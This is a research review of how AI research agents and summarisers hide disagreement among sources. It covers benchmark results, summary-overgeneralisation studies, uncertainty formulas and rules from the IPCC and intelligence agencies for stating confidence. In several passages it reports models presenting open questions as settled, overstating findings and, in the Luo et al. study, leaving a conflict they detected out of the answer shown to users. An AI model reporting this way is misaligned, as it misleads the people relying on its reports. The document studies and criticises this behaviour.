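| 5 | Replace the conclusion | So much that the evidence no longer supports its main point |

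The forecast scored 2, although the skeptic agent found more passages than the support agent. The judge is told not to count passages, because several may repeat one finding. The forecast was also fairly modest, since reinforcement learning can become "a mainstream component" even if other training methods succeed.

### What it found

Singha Roy and colleagues used 125 questions from four existing benchmarks. They took all 65 questions in ResearcherBench, which covers AI research, and all 25 in an expert-written part of ScholarQA-CS2. They also chose 18 questions from DeepResearch Bench II and 17 from ResearchRubrics, selecting open-ended ones that required a synthesis of the literature. The results therefore apply to difficult questions, where sources have many disagreements that a report could obscure.

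Four of the seven systems were general models with web search: GPT Luna 5.6, GPT Sol 5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open systems, DR Tulu and QUEST. For three of the seven, the table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, with the share that scored 4 or 5 in brackets.

| Questions from | GPT Sol 5.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini Deep Research |
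|---|---|---|---|
| ResearcherBench | 27.4% (2.3%) | 51.5% (3.6%) | 93.4% (35.3%) |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 24.8% (1.2%) | 44.7% (2.7%) | 90.2% (30.8%) |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 25.2% (1.8%) | 51.9% (8.5%) | 85.0% (22.5%) |
| ResearchRubrics | 25.0% (2.8%) | 54.0% (5.0%) | 92.0% (35.4%) |

Luna's share at 3 or more was 23 to 32 percent, close to Sol's. Sonnet 5 ranged from 46 to 60 percent, DR Tulu from 59 to 69 and QUEST from 55 to 73. The systems differed even more in how severely they smoothed over disagreement. Most of the conclusions that counted against Opus 5.5 needed one important qualification, whereas on three of the four sets, roughly a third of Gemini's needed substantial narrowing or worse.

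One of three patterns that recurred across systems is "unsupported composition", in which a report joins separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. For example, one report named three techniques that can each reduce the computing resources a model needs and concluded that together they would keep very large models fast, but the sources had not tested the three in combination.

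In "scope expansion", a report presents a result from a particular setting as a general one. A report on image models described a whole family of these models as less prone to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones. The evidence included findings that such models can be more prone to overfitting when training data is scarce, so this claim did hide a conflict. In the third pattern, "premature closure", a report presents an open question as settled. One report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on dissimilar data held by different institutions, although the report's sources showed that performance still fell as the data became more dissimilar.

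The wording of the question seemed to matter too. When a user asks which of two approaches is more promising, the system may drop qualifications to justify choosing one. Requests for an overview led some systems to generalize from a single finding to the whole topic. Singha Roy and colleagues observed these patterns while reading the reports, but didn't test them by rewording the same question.

### What the scores miss and exaggerate

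SmoothScore uses only the documents that a report cites. If a report cites studies A and B for "about 11 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" but never cites study C, the skeptic agent won't read C's figure of 30 percent, and the claim could receive a perfect score. If the report cites C even for a minor point, the agent could find that figure. The measure can therefore reward a system for leaving out a conflicting source altogether.

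Gemini cited more documents than Sol, but something else about the systems probably explains most of the difference in smoothing between systems. Gemini cited an average of 31 to 49 documents per report, depending on the benchmark, compared with 10 to 20 for Sol. Across the 28 combinations of system and benchmark, the rank correlation between documents cited and smoothing was 0.37, but among reports by the same system on the same benchmark, it was only 0.03. If citing more documents were enough to increase smoothing, each system's reports with more documents should have shown higher smoothing. That happened to some extent with Sol (0.27), but DR Tulu showed the opposite (−0.19). The correlation across systems is also weak evidence, since the 28 combinations involve only seven systems and Gemini is an outlier.

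The extraction step can make a report look worse than it is, because it keeps only the qualifications that appear next to the conclusion. A report that describes the conflict properly eight pages later gets no credit. This is a sensible way to judge what someone learns from the conclusion alone, but it is too strict as a test of whether the report discloses the conflict anywhere.

A high score also doesn't prove that sources disagreed. It can reflect a missing limitation or a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, such as the one about three cost-saving techniques, which no source had tested together. Gemini's 85 to 93 percent is therefore not a rate of hidden conflicts, and even the share of scores at 4 or 5 isn't one.

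The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. Two members of the research team scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58 percent and were within one point of each other on 96 percent. GPT-5 agreed with the first annotator almost as well, at 56 and 93 percent. However, of the claims that GPT-5 marked as materially smoothed (a score of 3 or more), that annotator scored only 62 percent that high. The rest seemed to need at most a caveat.

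The ranking of systems is more reliable than the percentages. On the 73 claims, Gemini's average score was 2.71 from the first annotator, 3.04 from GPT-5 and 4.42 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the annotator and all three model judges ranked Gemini highest, DR Tulu second and Luna lowest. GPT-5's scores exaggerated the gap between Luna and Gemini, which was 1.33 points compared with 0.75 in the annotator's scores. The sample contained claims from only these three systems, so it can't be used to check the difference between Sol and Opus 5.5.

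### Broader claims from a single study

Some of these changes occur even when a model summarizes a single text. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts from medical and general science journals and 600 of full medical articles. They began with four models widely used in January 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025.

They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first is a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't indicate how many members it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a result in the present tense. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one type of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The third is a recommendation for action. Two experts coded the texts, and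 a third person, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them with good agreement.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary of each, 89 of the summaries by LLaMA 3.3 70B contained one, as did 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 46 by DeepSeek. Across all the prompts they tried, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in these three models' summaries than in the abstracts. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points.

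Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, that would mean 83 percent of the models' summaries did. The experts were writing for other experts, so a comparison with press releases might favour the models more.

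These figures describe the form of the conclusions and don't establish that they were wrong. A present-tense conclusion can be justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence warranted it. Many of the broad conclusions also contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". The tested models are now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Developers' rankings also change between tests. Claude models stayed closest to the originals in this study, but in a 2026 test on a very different task, Claude Opus 5.5 had about twice Sol's share of smoothed conclusions.

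*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most models tend to make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it. When models rewrote scientific texts repeatedly, most of the shift came in the first version, whereas in medical texts it kept growing with each version. This matters for agents that condense pages into notes, clean up the notes and then write a report from them, because a tentative finding passes through at least three rewrites.

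Counting hedges can be misleading, though. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that compression tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. A summary can therefore sound cautious even when it omits the speaker's hesitation.

### One literature review from two sets of papers

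*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of rival theories being presented as complementary. The four researchers assembled 280 papers on a subject they knew, how food systems become more sustainable. Claude and the researchers each chose the 31 papers they considered most relevant, and only six were on both lists. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list, using the same prompt.

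The review based on Claude's selection followed the Multi-Level Perspective, an established theory in which innovations develop in protected niches and then change the wider system. According to Lahlou and colleagues, it presented other works as "variations or complements" of this theory. It then recommended that future research look for frameworks that better capture power and the experiences of the Global South. The review based on the researchers' selection showed that such work already existed, so the first review had presented an existing disagreement as a gap in the research.

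The second review set out competing theories and their contradictions, but it criticized the Multi-Level Perspective without explaining the theory and left out 11 of the 31 papers. One researcher spent eight hours identifying and filling the gaps. The review also used correct figures misleadingly. It reported that nature conservation provided less than 10 percent of income for 81 percent of participating Dutch farms, and questioned whether market-based change was viable. The original paper had used the figures to discuss how essential subsidies had been. A citation check would miss this change in the argument because the numbers are correct.

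It is unclear how much of the agreement in the first review came from Claude and how much from the papers. Researchers sometimes present their own work as an extension of a dominant theory, and a faithful review of such papers would call them complementary. Lahlou and colleagues didn't report checking each paper for this. They also did the judging themselves, on a single topic, and favoured a less prominent theory that neither of Claude's reviews had mentioned. Their account is good evidence that the choice of papers can determine whether a review includes a debate, but weaker evidence that a model will blend theories that clearly conflict in its sources.

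The researchers also found that asking Claude to show more conflict can push its argument too far. Claude compared its second review with a version they had edited and suggested giving contradictions more prominence in place of "smooth narratives". When they asked it to carry out its suggestions, it produced a much longer and more political text. They eventually had to ask for a toned-down version because the argument had moved beyond what they believed.

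### Measured causes and conjectures

One plausible cause of smoothing is that agents don't read what they cite. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and those pages came from just 20 of its 65 reports. But systems that opened more of their cited pages didn't always smooth less. QUEST opened 29 to 74 percent, depending on the benchmark, and Opus 5.5 opened at most 2.3 percent, yet QUEST smoothed more. When QUEST visited a page, a separate model gave it only an extract chosen to suit its stated goal, so QUEST may not have seen important qualifications. The Claude models' search tool returned page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues couldn't tell how much of a page those models had seen without opening it.

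They therefore tested the effect of reading directly. Luna and Sonnet 5 answered 61 of the ResearcherBench questions again. In some runs, the prompt contained the full text of the documents the original report cited, and web search was off. In some, the system received instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

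| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

Missing text is evidently part of the cause, since the same instructions worked much better when the full documents were available. But Sonnet 5 still smoothed half of its conclusions when it had every document, so missing text isn't the whole cause. The instructions also named the faults that SmoothScore penalizes, so a lower score is unsurprising. In Singha Roy and colleagues' examples, the reports often kept their main conclusions and added the missing limits.

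A vaguer instruction had the opposite effect in the earlier study. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion rose by a factor of 1.9, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved instead. Instructions may need to specify which details to keep, but comparing the two studies can't confirm this because they used different models and tasks.

Studies conflict on whether lowering a model's temperature reduces distortion. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested greedy decoding, which is essentially temperature 0 because the model always picks the most probable next word, and found that it consistently increased distortion, mainly towards greater certainty. Both results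 could be right, since one concerns the breadth of conclusions and the other their certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 result rests on 400 summaries at temperature 0. For now, the evidence doesn't support recommending a low temperature as a general protection against smoothing.

Explanations based on training are still conjectures. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that models learn to supply them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overuse generic statements because they overrate their credibility. Lahlou and colleagues blame both the dominance of mainstream views in training data and commercial tuning that favours uncontroversial answers. They suspect that papers were missing from the second review simply because there was too much text for the model to process at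 once. None of these studies changed a model's training to see whether smoothing would decrease.

Readers can't tell from finished reports which of these explanations is correct. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that current research agents leave no trace that would let anyone reconstruct how they weighed conflicting evidence. Two agents could both write that "careless ordering and underfunding together cause shortages", one because its notes already omitted the disagreement and the other because it removed the disagreement when writing the final draft.

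## How does disagreement among sources differ from the model's own uncertainty?

An agent can arrive at "50 percent" because its sources contradict each other, because they agree that the odds are even, or because it found nothing and guessed. Suppose a clinic manager asks whether there will be an insulin shortage this winter. The table gives three hypothetical search results and the sentence a faithful report should include for each.

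| What the agent found | What the report should tell the manager |
|---|---|
| The health ministry is certain there will be no shortage, and the pharmacists' association is certain there will be one. | "The health ministry rules out an insulin shortage this winter, but the pharmacists' association is certain there will be one." |
| Both put the chance at 50 percent, because supplies depend on whether a factory passes an inspection. | "The ministry and the association both put the chance of a shortage at 50 percent, depending on a factory inspection." |
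| No page has a usable forecast. When pressed for a number, the model guesses 50 percent. | "The search turned up no usable forecast of insulin supplies for this winter." |

The manager can't tell from "50 percent" alone which step to take. If the forecasts contradict each other, she can ask both organizations why. If they agree on even odds, she can wait for the inspection. If the agent found nothing, she can call her supplier.

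### Splitting the uncertainty

The difference between contradictory forecasts and shared even odds can be calculated using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when the odds are even. Let pᵢ be the distribution that source i gives and wᵢ the weight the agent gives that source, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted mixture is m = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ, and its entropy splits exactly into two parts:

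H(m) = Σᵢ wᵢH(pᵢ) + D, where D = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ pᵢ(x) log₂(pᵢ(x)/m(x))

The first part is the average doubt that the sources themselves report. D measures their disagreement and is known as the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero if every source with a positive weight gives the same distribution. (To check the identity, split the logarithm in D. The pᵢ part gives minus the average entropy, and the m part gives H(m), because the weighted pᵢ add up to m.)

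With equal weights, all three pairs of forecasts below average 50 percent.

| Chance of a shortage in the two forecasts | Total uncertainty | Doubt within the forecasts | Disagreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% and 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

This formula does not apply to the model's guess because there is no source to enter. If someone entered the model itself as the only source, with a weight of 1, the result would be 1 bit of doubt and no disagreement. Two informed forecasts of even odds give the same result, so the guess would look like an informed forecast.

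The result also depends on how the agent weights the sources. If it weights ten pages equally, and nine repeat the ministry's denial while one carries the association's warning, the disagreement falls from 1 bit to 0.47, even though the nine pages share one evidence root. If the agent gives the association no weight, the disagreement falls to zero, and silent selection likewise removes the disagreement from a report.

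The variance of numerical estimates splits in a similar way. In an equal mixture of the three clinic studies, the average variance within the studies is 4 and the variance between them is 80.9, so disagreement makes up 95 percent of the total. Some of that disagreement arises only because study C defines a shortage more broadly.

### The model's doubts about its own work

Anyone using the formula has to supply the list of sources, their distributions and their weights, and an agent can get any of them wrong. It might have missed a third forecast because it searched only in English. It might have misread the association's warning, which was really about last winter. Or it might have given the ministry too much weight.

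More searching and careful rereading can reduce these doubts, but not the disagreement between the ministry and the association. But a reading error can make sources appear to disagree when they don't. If the association had actually ruled out a shortage this winter, the correct figure would be 0 percent instead of 50.

An agent that doubts its reading should therefore report that doubt separately, as in "The association's forecast was available only as a search snippet." Agents would often need such a sentence, because they cite many pages they haven't opened. Doubts about the weights are harder to report honestly, because models are poor at identifying which document shaped their answer, as Naphade's removal test showed.

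### Why the usual labels don't fit

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as ambiguity, randomness or noise that nobody can resolve, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the best model, which more training data can usually correct. Researchers don't use these terms consistently enough to call source conflict aleatoric and the model's own uncertainty epistemic.

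The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) associates aleatoric uncertainty mainly with data and lists conflicting information among the uncertainties that come from training data. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) instead treats unresolved conflict between retrieved pages as epistemic uncertainty.

Both choices are defensible, because the label depends on whose knowledge we mean. More training wouldn't settle the dispute over insulin, so it looks irreducible from the model's side. But either the ministry or the association is wrong, and someone with access to the supplier's stock records could probably find out which. The forecasts of even odds are just as ambiguous, because the inspection's outcome may be a matter of chance, or perhaps neither forecaster visited the factory.

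Machine-learning researchers also apply the entropy formula to several models instead of several sources. They call the disagreement term epistemic because models tend to converge as they get more training data. An agent that reads more pages won't bring the ministry and the association closer to agreement, so it is misleading to call their disagreement epistemic.

### Confidence that hardly reacts to conflict

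An early test found that a model's confidence often didn't fall when its sources disagreed, so readers can't rely on low scores to spot such conflicts. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, used a question-answering system that read 100 Wikipedia passages. They replaced the correct answer with another name or number in some of the passages that contained it, then checked whether the system became less confident in the correct answer.

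On one set of questions, the model's confidence fell in 48 percent of cases when researchers altered a quarter of the passages, and in 52 percent when they altered all of them. A score that moved up and down at random would also fall about half the time. The results were better on a second set of questions, where confidence fell in 62 and 74 percent of cases.

Chen and colleagues then trained a separate program to withhold an answer when the passages conflicted. It scored 98.6 percent on altered passages like those it had trained on, but only 13.6 percent on conflicts that arose because a question had two reasonable interpretations. The researchers considered withholding an answer a partial solution and wrote that systems should tell users about the competing answers. The system they tested is far weaker than current models, so the numbers are of historical interest.

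A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion, although it also used small models. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two 8-billion-parameter models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models received a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two passages that contradicted it. Their average confidence was similar in both conditions, but when the passages conflicted, their calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 31.6 percent higher for one model and 35.1 percent higher for the other. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

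Liu and colleagues propose that when retrieved passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it learned in training and state the confidence it would have had without any passages. This may produce better-calibrated numbers, but the clinic manager would get only the model's own estimate and would not learn that the ministry and the association disagree.

A model's confidence can reflect disagreement among sources more closely when the system checks each source separately. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) had models verify claims against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia. Confidence was highest when all three led to the same verdict, and lowest and most varied when none agreed, though this pattern was clearer in some models than others. The paper recommends showing the confidence for each source next to the verdict. A reader could see, for example, that Google supports a claim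 and Wikipedia doesn't, which a single score would hide.

### EvidentialRAG: answer, explain or decline

The system that Hossain and colleagues built, EvidentialRAG, tries to measure conflict before it writes an answer. It retrieves five passages. A small model, Llama-3-8B, extracts the answer that each passage supports and scores the evidence for it. The system merges answers that differ only in wording, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If there are M possible answers and passage i provides evidence eᵢⱼ for answer j, the system calculates

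bᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ/Sᵢ and uᵢ = M/Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = M + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is the belief in answer j based on passage i, and uᵢ is the share of belief not assigned to any answer. An irrelevant passage provides no evidence for any answer, so its uᵢ is 1.

The system then combines the passages one after another. The conflict K between two passages is the sum of the products of their beliefs in different answers. The uncommitted share after combining passages 1 and 2 is

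U = u₁u₂ + λK

with λ set to 0.6. The system divides the remaining belief among the answers according to their non-conflicting support, then repeats the process with the next passage. If the final U is below 0.35, a larger model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree. At 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer and explains what further evidence it would need.

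The table shows the results of these formulas for the insulin cases and adds a single weak page. Each forecast is assumed to have a total evidence score of 18, and the possible answers are "shortage" and "no shortage".

| Evidence | Conflict K | Final U | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast for each answer | 0.81 | 0.50 | Explains that the sources disagree |
| Two forecasts, each split evenly between the answers | 0.41 | 0.25 | Answers directly |
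| No usable page | 0 | 1.00 | Declines to give a definite answer |
| One page with a score of 2 for "shortage" | 0 | 0.50 | Explains that the sources disagree |

EvidentialRAG handles the contradictory forecasts and the empty search well. But it finds substantial conflict between two forecasts that agree completely, because each puts some belief on both answers. It then has to answer directly although the answers are tied. (This wouldn't happen if Llama-3-8B listed "even odds" as an answer in its own right.)

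The weak page is a bigger problem. It has the same U as the flat contradiction, so the system instructs the larger model to report a disagreement that doesn't exist. The larger model also receives a summary of the evidence and might detect the mistake. The conflict measure K would easily distinguish the two cases, but the system uses the average K only as a diagnostic, not to choose a response.

The order of the passages also affects U. Suppose two strong passages predict a shortage and one equally strong passage denies it. If the denial comes last, U is 0.54 and the system reports the disagreement. If the denial comes first or second, U is 0.19 and the system answers only that there will be a shortage. The evidence is the same in every order, so it doesn't justify the difference.

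Still, EvidentialRAG did better than its rivals in the published tests. Hossain and colleagues counted a response as resolving a conflict if it acknowledged the disagreement, summarized the competing claims and avoided overconfidence. On ambiguous questions from the CRAG benchmark, EvidentialRAG did this 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 35.2 percent for the best alternative and 12.1 percent for a plain system that put all the passages in the prompt. Without the step that preserves conflict, the rate fell to 36.5 percent, so the calculation seems to help despite its flaws.

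It also made unsupported or contradicted statements in fewer responses (34.8 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for the best alternative). Some of that improvement may come from declining to answer more often (39.2 percent of cases, compared with 25.1 percent), though the quality of its answers also rose. It declined only 5.2 percent of questions without conflicting evidence, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately.

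The paper reports a precision of 72.5 percent and a recall of 68.3 percent for refusals, with a combined F1 score of 71.5. One of these figures must be wrong, because an F1 score can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which here is 70.4. The error is small and doesn't affect the comparison, but the results need independent confirmation, preferably on models newer than Llama 3.

The value of λ determines whether disagreement alone can make the system decline to answer. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs its model not to abstain merely because sources disagree, since the user may need an answer that describes the disagreement. EvidentialRAG likewise does not abstain on the insulin forecasts when λ is 0.6, but if λ were 1, a setting that did almost as well in the tests, U would be 0.82 and the system would decline to give the manager a definite answer.

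### ERA: memory against retrieved text

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different conflict, between what a model learned in training and the passages it retrieves. It adds two small classifiers to a language model. One receives only the question, and the other receives the question with the passages. Both estimate which of four situations applies, defined by whether the model can answer from its training and whether the passages contain the answer. Each classifier can leave some belief uncommitted, as a passage can in EvidentialRAG.

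ERA then groups the four situations into "supported", where the passages contain the answer, and "unsupported", where they don't. If s₁ and n₁ are the question-only classifier's beliefs in "supported" and "unsupported", and s₂ and n₂ are the other classifier's, the conflict score is

κ = s₁n₂ + n₁s₂

If the question-only classifier gives 0.8 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the other classifier gives the reverse, κ is 0.65. If the question-only classifier instead leaves 0.9 uncommitted and gives 0.05 to each, κ falls to 0.045. Ignorance therefore produces little measured conflict, which is an advantage over a single confidence score.

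However, κ doesn't compare answers. If the model learned in training that the ministry ruled out a shortage, and a page reports that the ministry predicted one, the two classifiers may both be confident that the passages contain an answer. If both assign 0.8 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", κ would be only 0.16. It is also odd that the question-only classifier has to judge whether the passages contain the answer without receiving them as input.

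ERA uses κ only in training, so readers never see it. An example with a high κ gets more weight, provided the classifier given the passages is fairly certain. In the first calculation above, the example would count 1.59 times as much as one without conflict. If neither the model's memory nor the passages contain the answer, the training favours "I don't know" and penalises even the correct answer, which the model could have produced only by luck. This rule suits an agent that has found no usable forecast and would otherwise guess 50 percent.

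ERA was better than the other methods at deciding when to answer and when to abstain. Its combined score for the two was 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for DTA, the strongest alternative.

Shin and colleagues also calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions with and without retrieved passages. This is the disagreement term from the entropy formula, with memory and retrieved text as the two sources. The divergence was 0.039 higher for conflicting examples than for consistent ones, compared with a difference of 0.005 in a model with ordinary training. The improvement is small, since the divergence can reach 1 bit when two sources have equal weight.

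EvidentialRAG is more useful than ERA for a research report because it measures conflict between sources and can report it to the reader. ERA separates conflict from ignorance more clearly, but it cannot represent two web pages that contradict each other. It gives the user either an answer or "I don't know", and neither response to the insulin question would reveal that two forecasts exist.

### Is one number enough?

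Shin and colleagues object to single confidence scores because these scores combine a lack of knowledge with ambiguity in the data, and because merging the model's memory and retrieved text into one output hides conflicts between them. The same objection applies to web sources, where disagreement isn't rare. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 25 percent of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

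But the clinic manager still has to decide whether to buy a reserve of insulin. If the reserve costs 20,000 euros and an unprepared clinic would lose 50,000 in a shortage, a 50 percent chance of a shortage means an expected loss of 25,000, so buying is cheaper on average. That calculation is the same whether her sources disagreed, agreed on even odds or didn't exist. A report that described the dispute at length but gave no probability would leave her to estimate one herself, probably with less information than the agent had.

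The reply is correct if she has to decide immediately, but not if she can find out more first. Suppose that calls to the ministry and the association would cost 1,000 euros in staff time and reveal which forecast is right. She would then buy the reserve only if a shortage was coming, so her expected cost would be 11,000 euros (half of 20,000, plus 1,000) instead of 20,000. If both organizations instead gave even odds because of the factory inspection, the probability would still be 50 percent, but the calls would achieve nothing and so would not be worth making.

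A single number also doesn't show how far new evidence should move it. If two forecasts give a 50 percent chance and a third gives 60, an equally weighted average rises only to about 53. If the 50 percent was instead the model's own guess, the first usable forecast should largely replace it.

A report that gives a probability should also include the basis for it, which takes only a sentence. A single score is most harmful when it replaces that explanation. Some institutions already use separate scales for likelihood and for confidence in the evidence.

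### Whether models word the doubts differently

There is little direct evidence on whether models use different words for source conflict and for their own ignorance. A good test would give the same model all three insulin cases and compare its answers. Researchers have so far tested parts of this, mostly with conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to answer once from a supplied text and once from its own knowledge. With a simple prompt, it got both answers right in only 3.1 percent of cases, usually because it gave just one. A prompt that kept the two sources apart and repeated the question raised this to 56.9 percent. Wang and colleagues argued that models should present both answers and let the user choose. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the gain shows that a model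 can fail to separate its sources simply because the prompt doesn't make it separate them.

Two tests from 2026 accept different expressions of doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses short stories, some of which don't contain enough evidence to answer a question. It compares three ways of expressing doubt: words such as "might", the answer "I don't know" and a rating from 1 to 5. All three are reasonable when evidence is missing, but the clinic manager would not learn from any of them that two forecasts contradict each other.

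*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) applies a stricter standard to agents that face conflicting information. Its LLM judge gives credit only if the final answer identifies a specific conflict or alternative, so "insufficient data" and "please verify" don't count. The judge would accept "the ministry and the association disagree" but reject "it is uncertain whether there will be a shortage". This standard is right for contradictory forecasts, but an agent that found no forecast would be correct to report insufficient data.

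The most detailed results come from Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They chose 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that five recent models could reliably answer, then gave the models convincing documents that supported a wrong answer. When the models had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences, only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5.4 mentioned the conflict most often.

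Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. They had sometimes detected the conflict but left it out of the justification. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned conflicts mainly in the justification.

Luo and colleagues also set the models realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, and judged whether a reader could tell which claims came from the document and which from the model. This became harder as the document's format became more formal, from a social media post to a scientific article. If web reports follow the same pattern, readers will have the most trouble telling a model's additions from its sources' claims when the sources look most authoritative.

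In these tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A report may therefore express no doubt either because the model found nothing wrong or because it accepted a plausible false source.

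## How should a faithful report word and weigh a disagreement?

A faithful report states who found what, explains why the findings differ as far as possible, and says which finding it favors and why. Climate scientists, medical reviewers and intelligence analysts already follow written rules for this. Many of these rules would suit an AI report, but some depend on a team of experts who can vouch for their own judgment.

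### Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell IPCC authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The authors then use these two ratings, but no fixed formula, to judge their confidence in the finding on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give the two ratings without a confidence level.

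Likelihood is a separate scale for the probability of an event or outcome. Authors should normally use it only when their confidence is high or very high, so "likely" on its own also implies good evidence. The phrase "about as likely as not" means a probability of 33 to 66 percent, and authors must not use it to express a lack of knowledge. In the insulin example, the two forecasters' agreement on even odds would justify the phrase, but a model's guess of 50 percent after finding no forecast would not.

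An AI report can easily give the two ratings in plain words, such as "two surveys agree, and a third, with a wider definition, doesn't". Confidence levels are harder to adopt because IPCC authors have to back each finding with a "traceable account", a description in the text of how they evaluated the evidence and agreement. A model that writes "high confidence" copies the label without doing that evaluation, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, models' stated confidence hardly changed when passages contradicted each other. An AI report would do better to describe how the evidence and agreement were evaluated, without adding a confidence level.

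The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. An agent could similarly record each source's figure and definition in its notes before it drafts a conclusion.

US intelligence agencies separate confidence from likelihood even more strictly. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A research note from the National Intelligence University reports that senior readers' questions had shown confusion about such sentences. "We have low confidence that an insulin shortage is likely" could mean that a shortage is probable but the sources are poor, or that the analysts doubt a shortage is probable. Two sentences remove the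 ambiguity: "An insulin shortage is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because the forecast comes from a single supplier."

Following this rule in an AI report takes almost no effort. Doubt in the sources and the agent's doubt about its own search also belong in separate sentences.

The agencies' words for likelihood shouldn't be copied without their percentages, because the two institutions define the same words differently.

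| Term | IPCC (2010) | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not; roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

A 60 percent chance is "likely" in an intelligence assessment and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC report, so an agent that reads both could report a disagreement between two sources that give the same probability. Where a source gives a number, the report should too. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a probability range to words like these when authors have enough information to give one.

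ODNI also requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences in judgment, such as those between two agencies, and to distinguish what the sources contain from what the analysts assume. Analysts must not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A research agent that discloses a conflict by listing three figures but leaves the choice to the reader would fall short of this standard, unless the evidence gives no reason to prefer one.

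### When findings don't match

Medical reviewers use the GRADE system to rate how certain a body of evidence is. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the system's current short version, defines inconsistency as unexplained variability in results across studies. It uses two invented sets of four trials each to show why a pooled result isn't enough. In both sets, the pooled result is a reduction in risk of about a quarter. In one set, each trial found a reduction of 24 to 29 percent. In the other, two trials found that the treatment cut the risk by more than half, and two found that it raised the risk by 17 and 25 percent. A report that gave only the pooled result would describe both sets in the same words.

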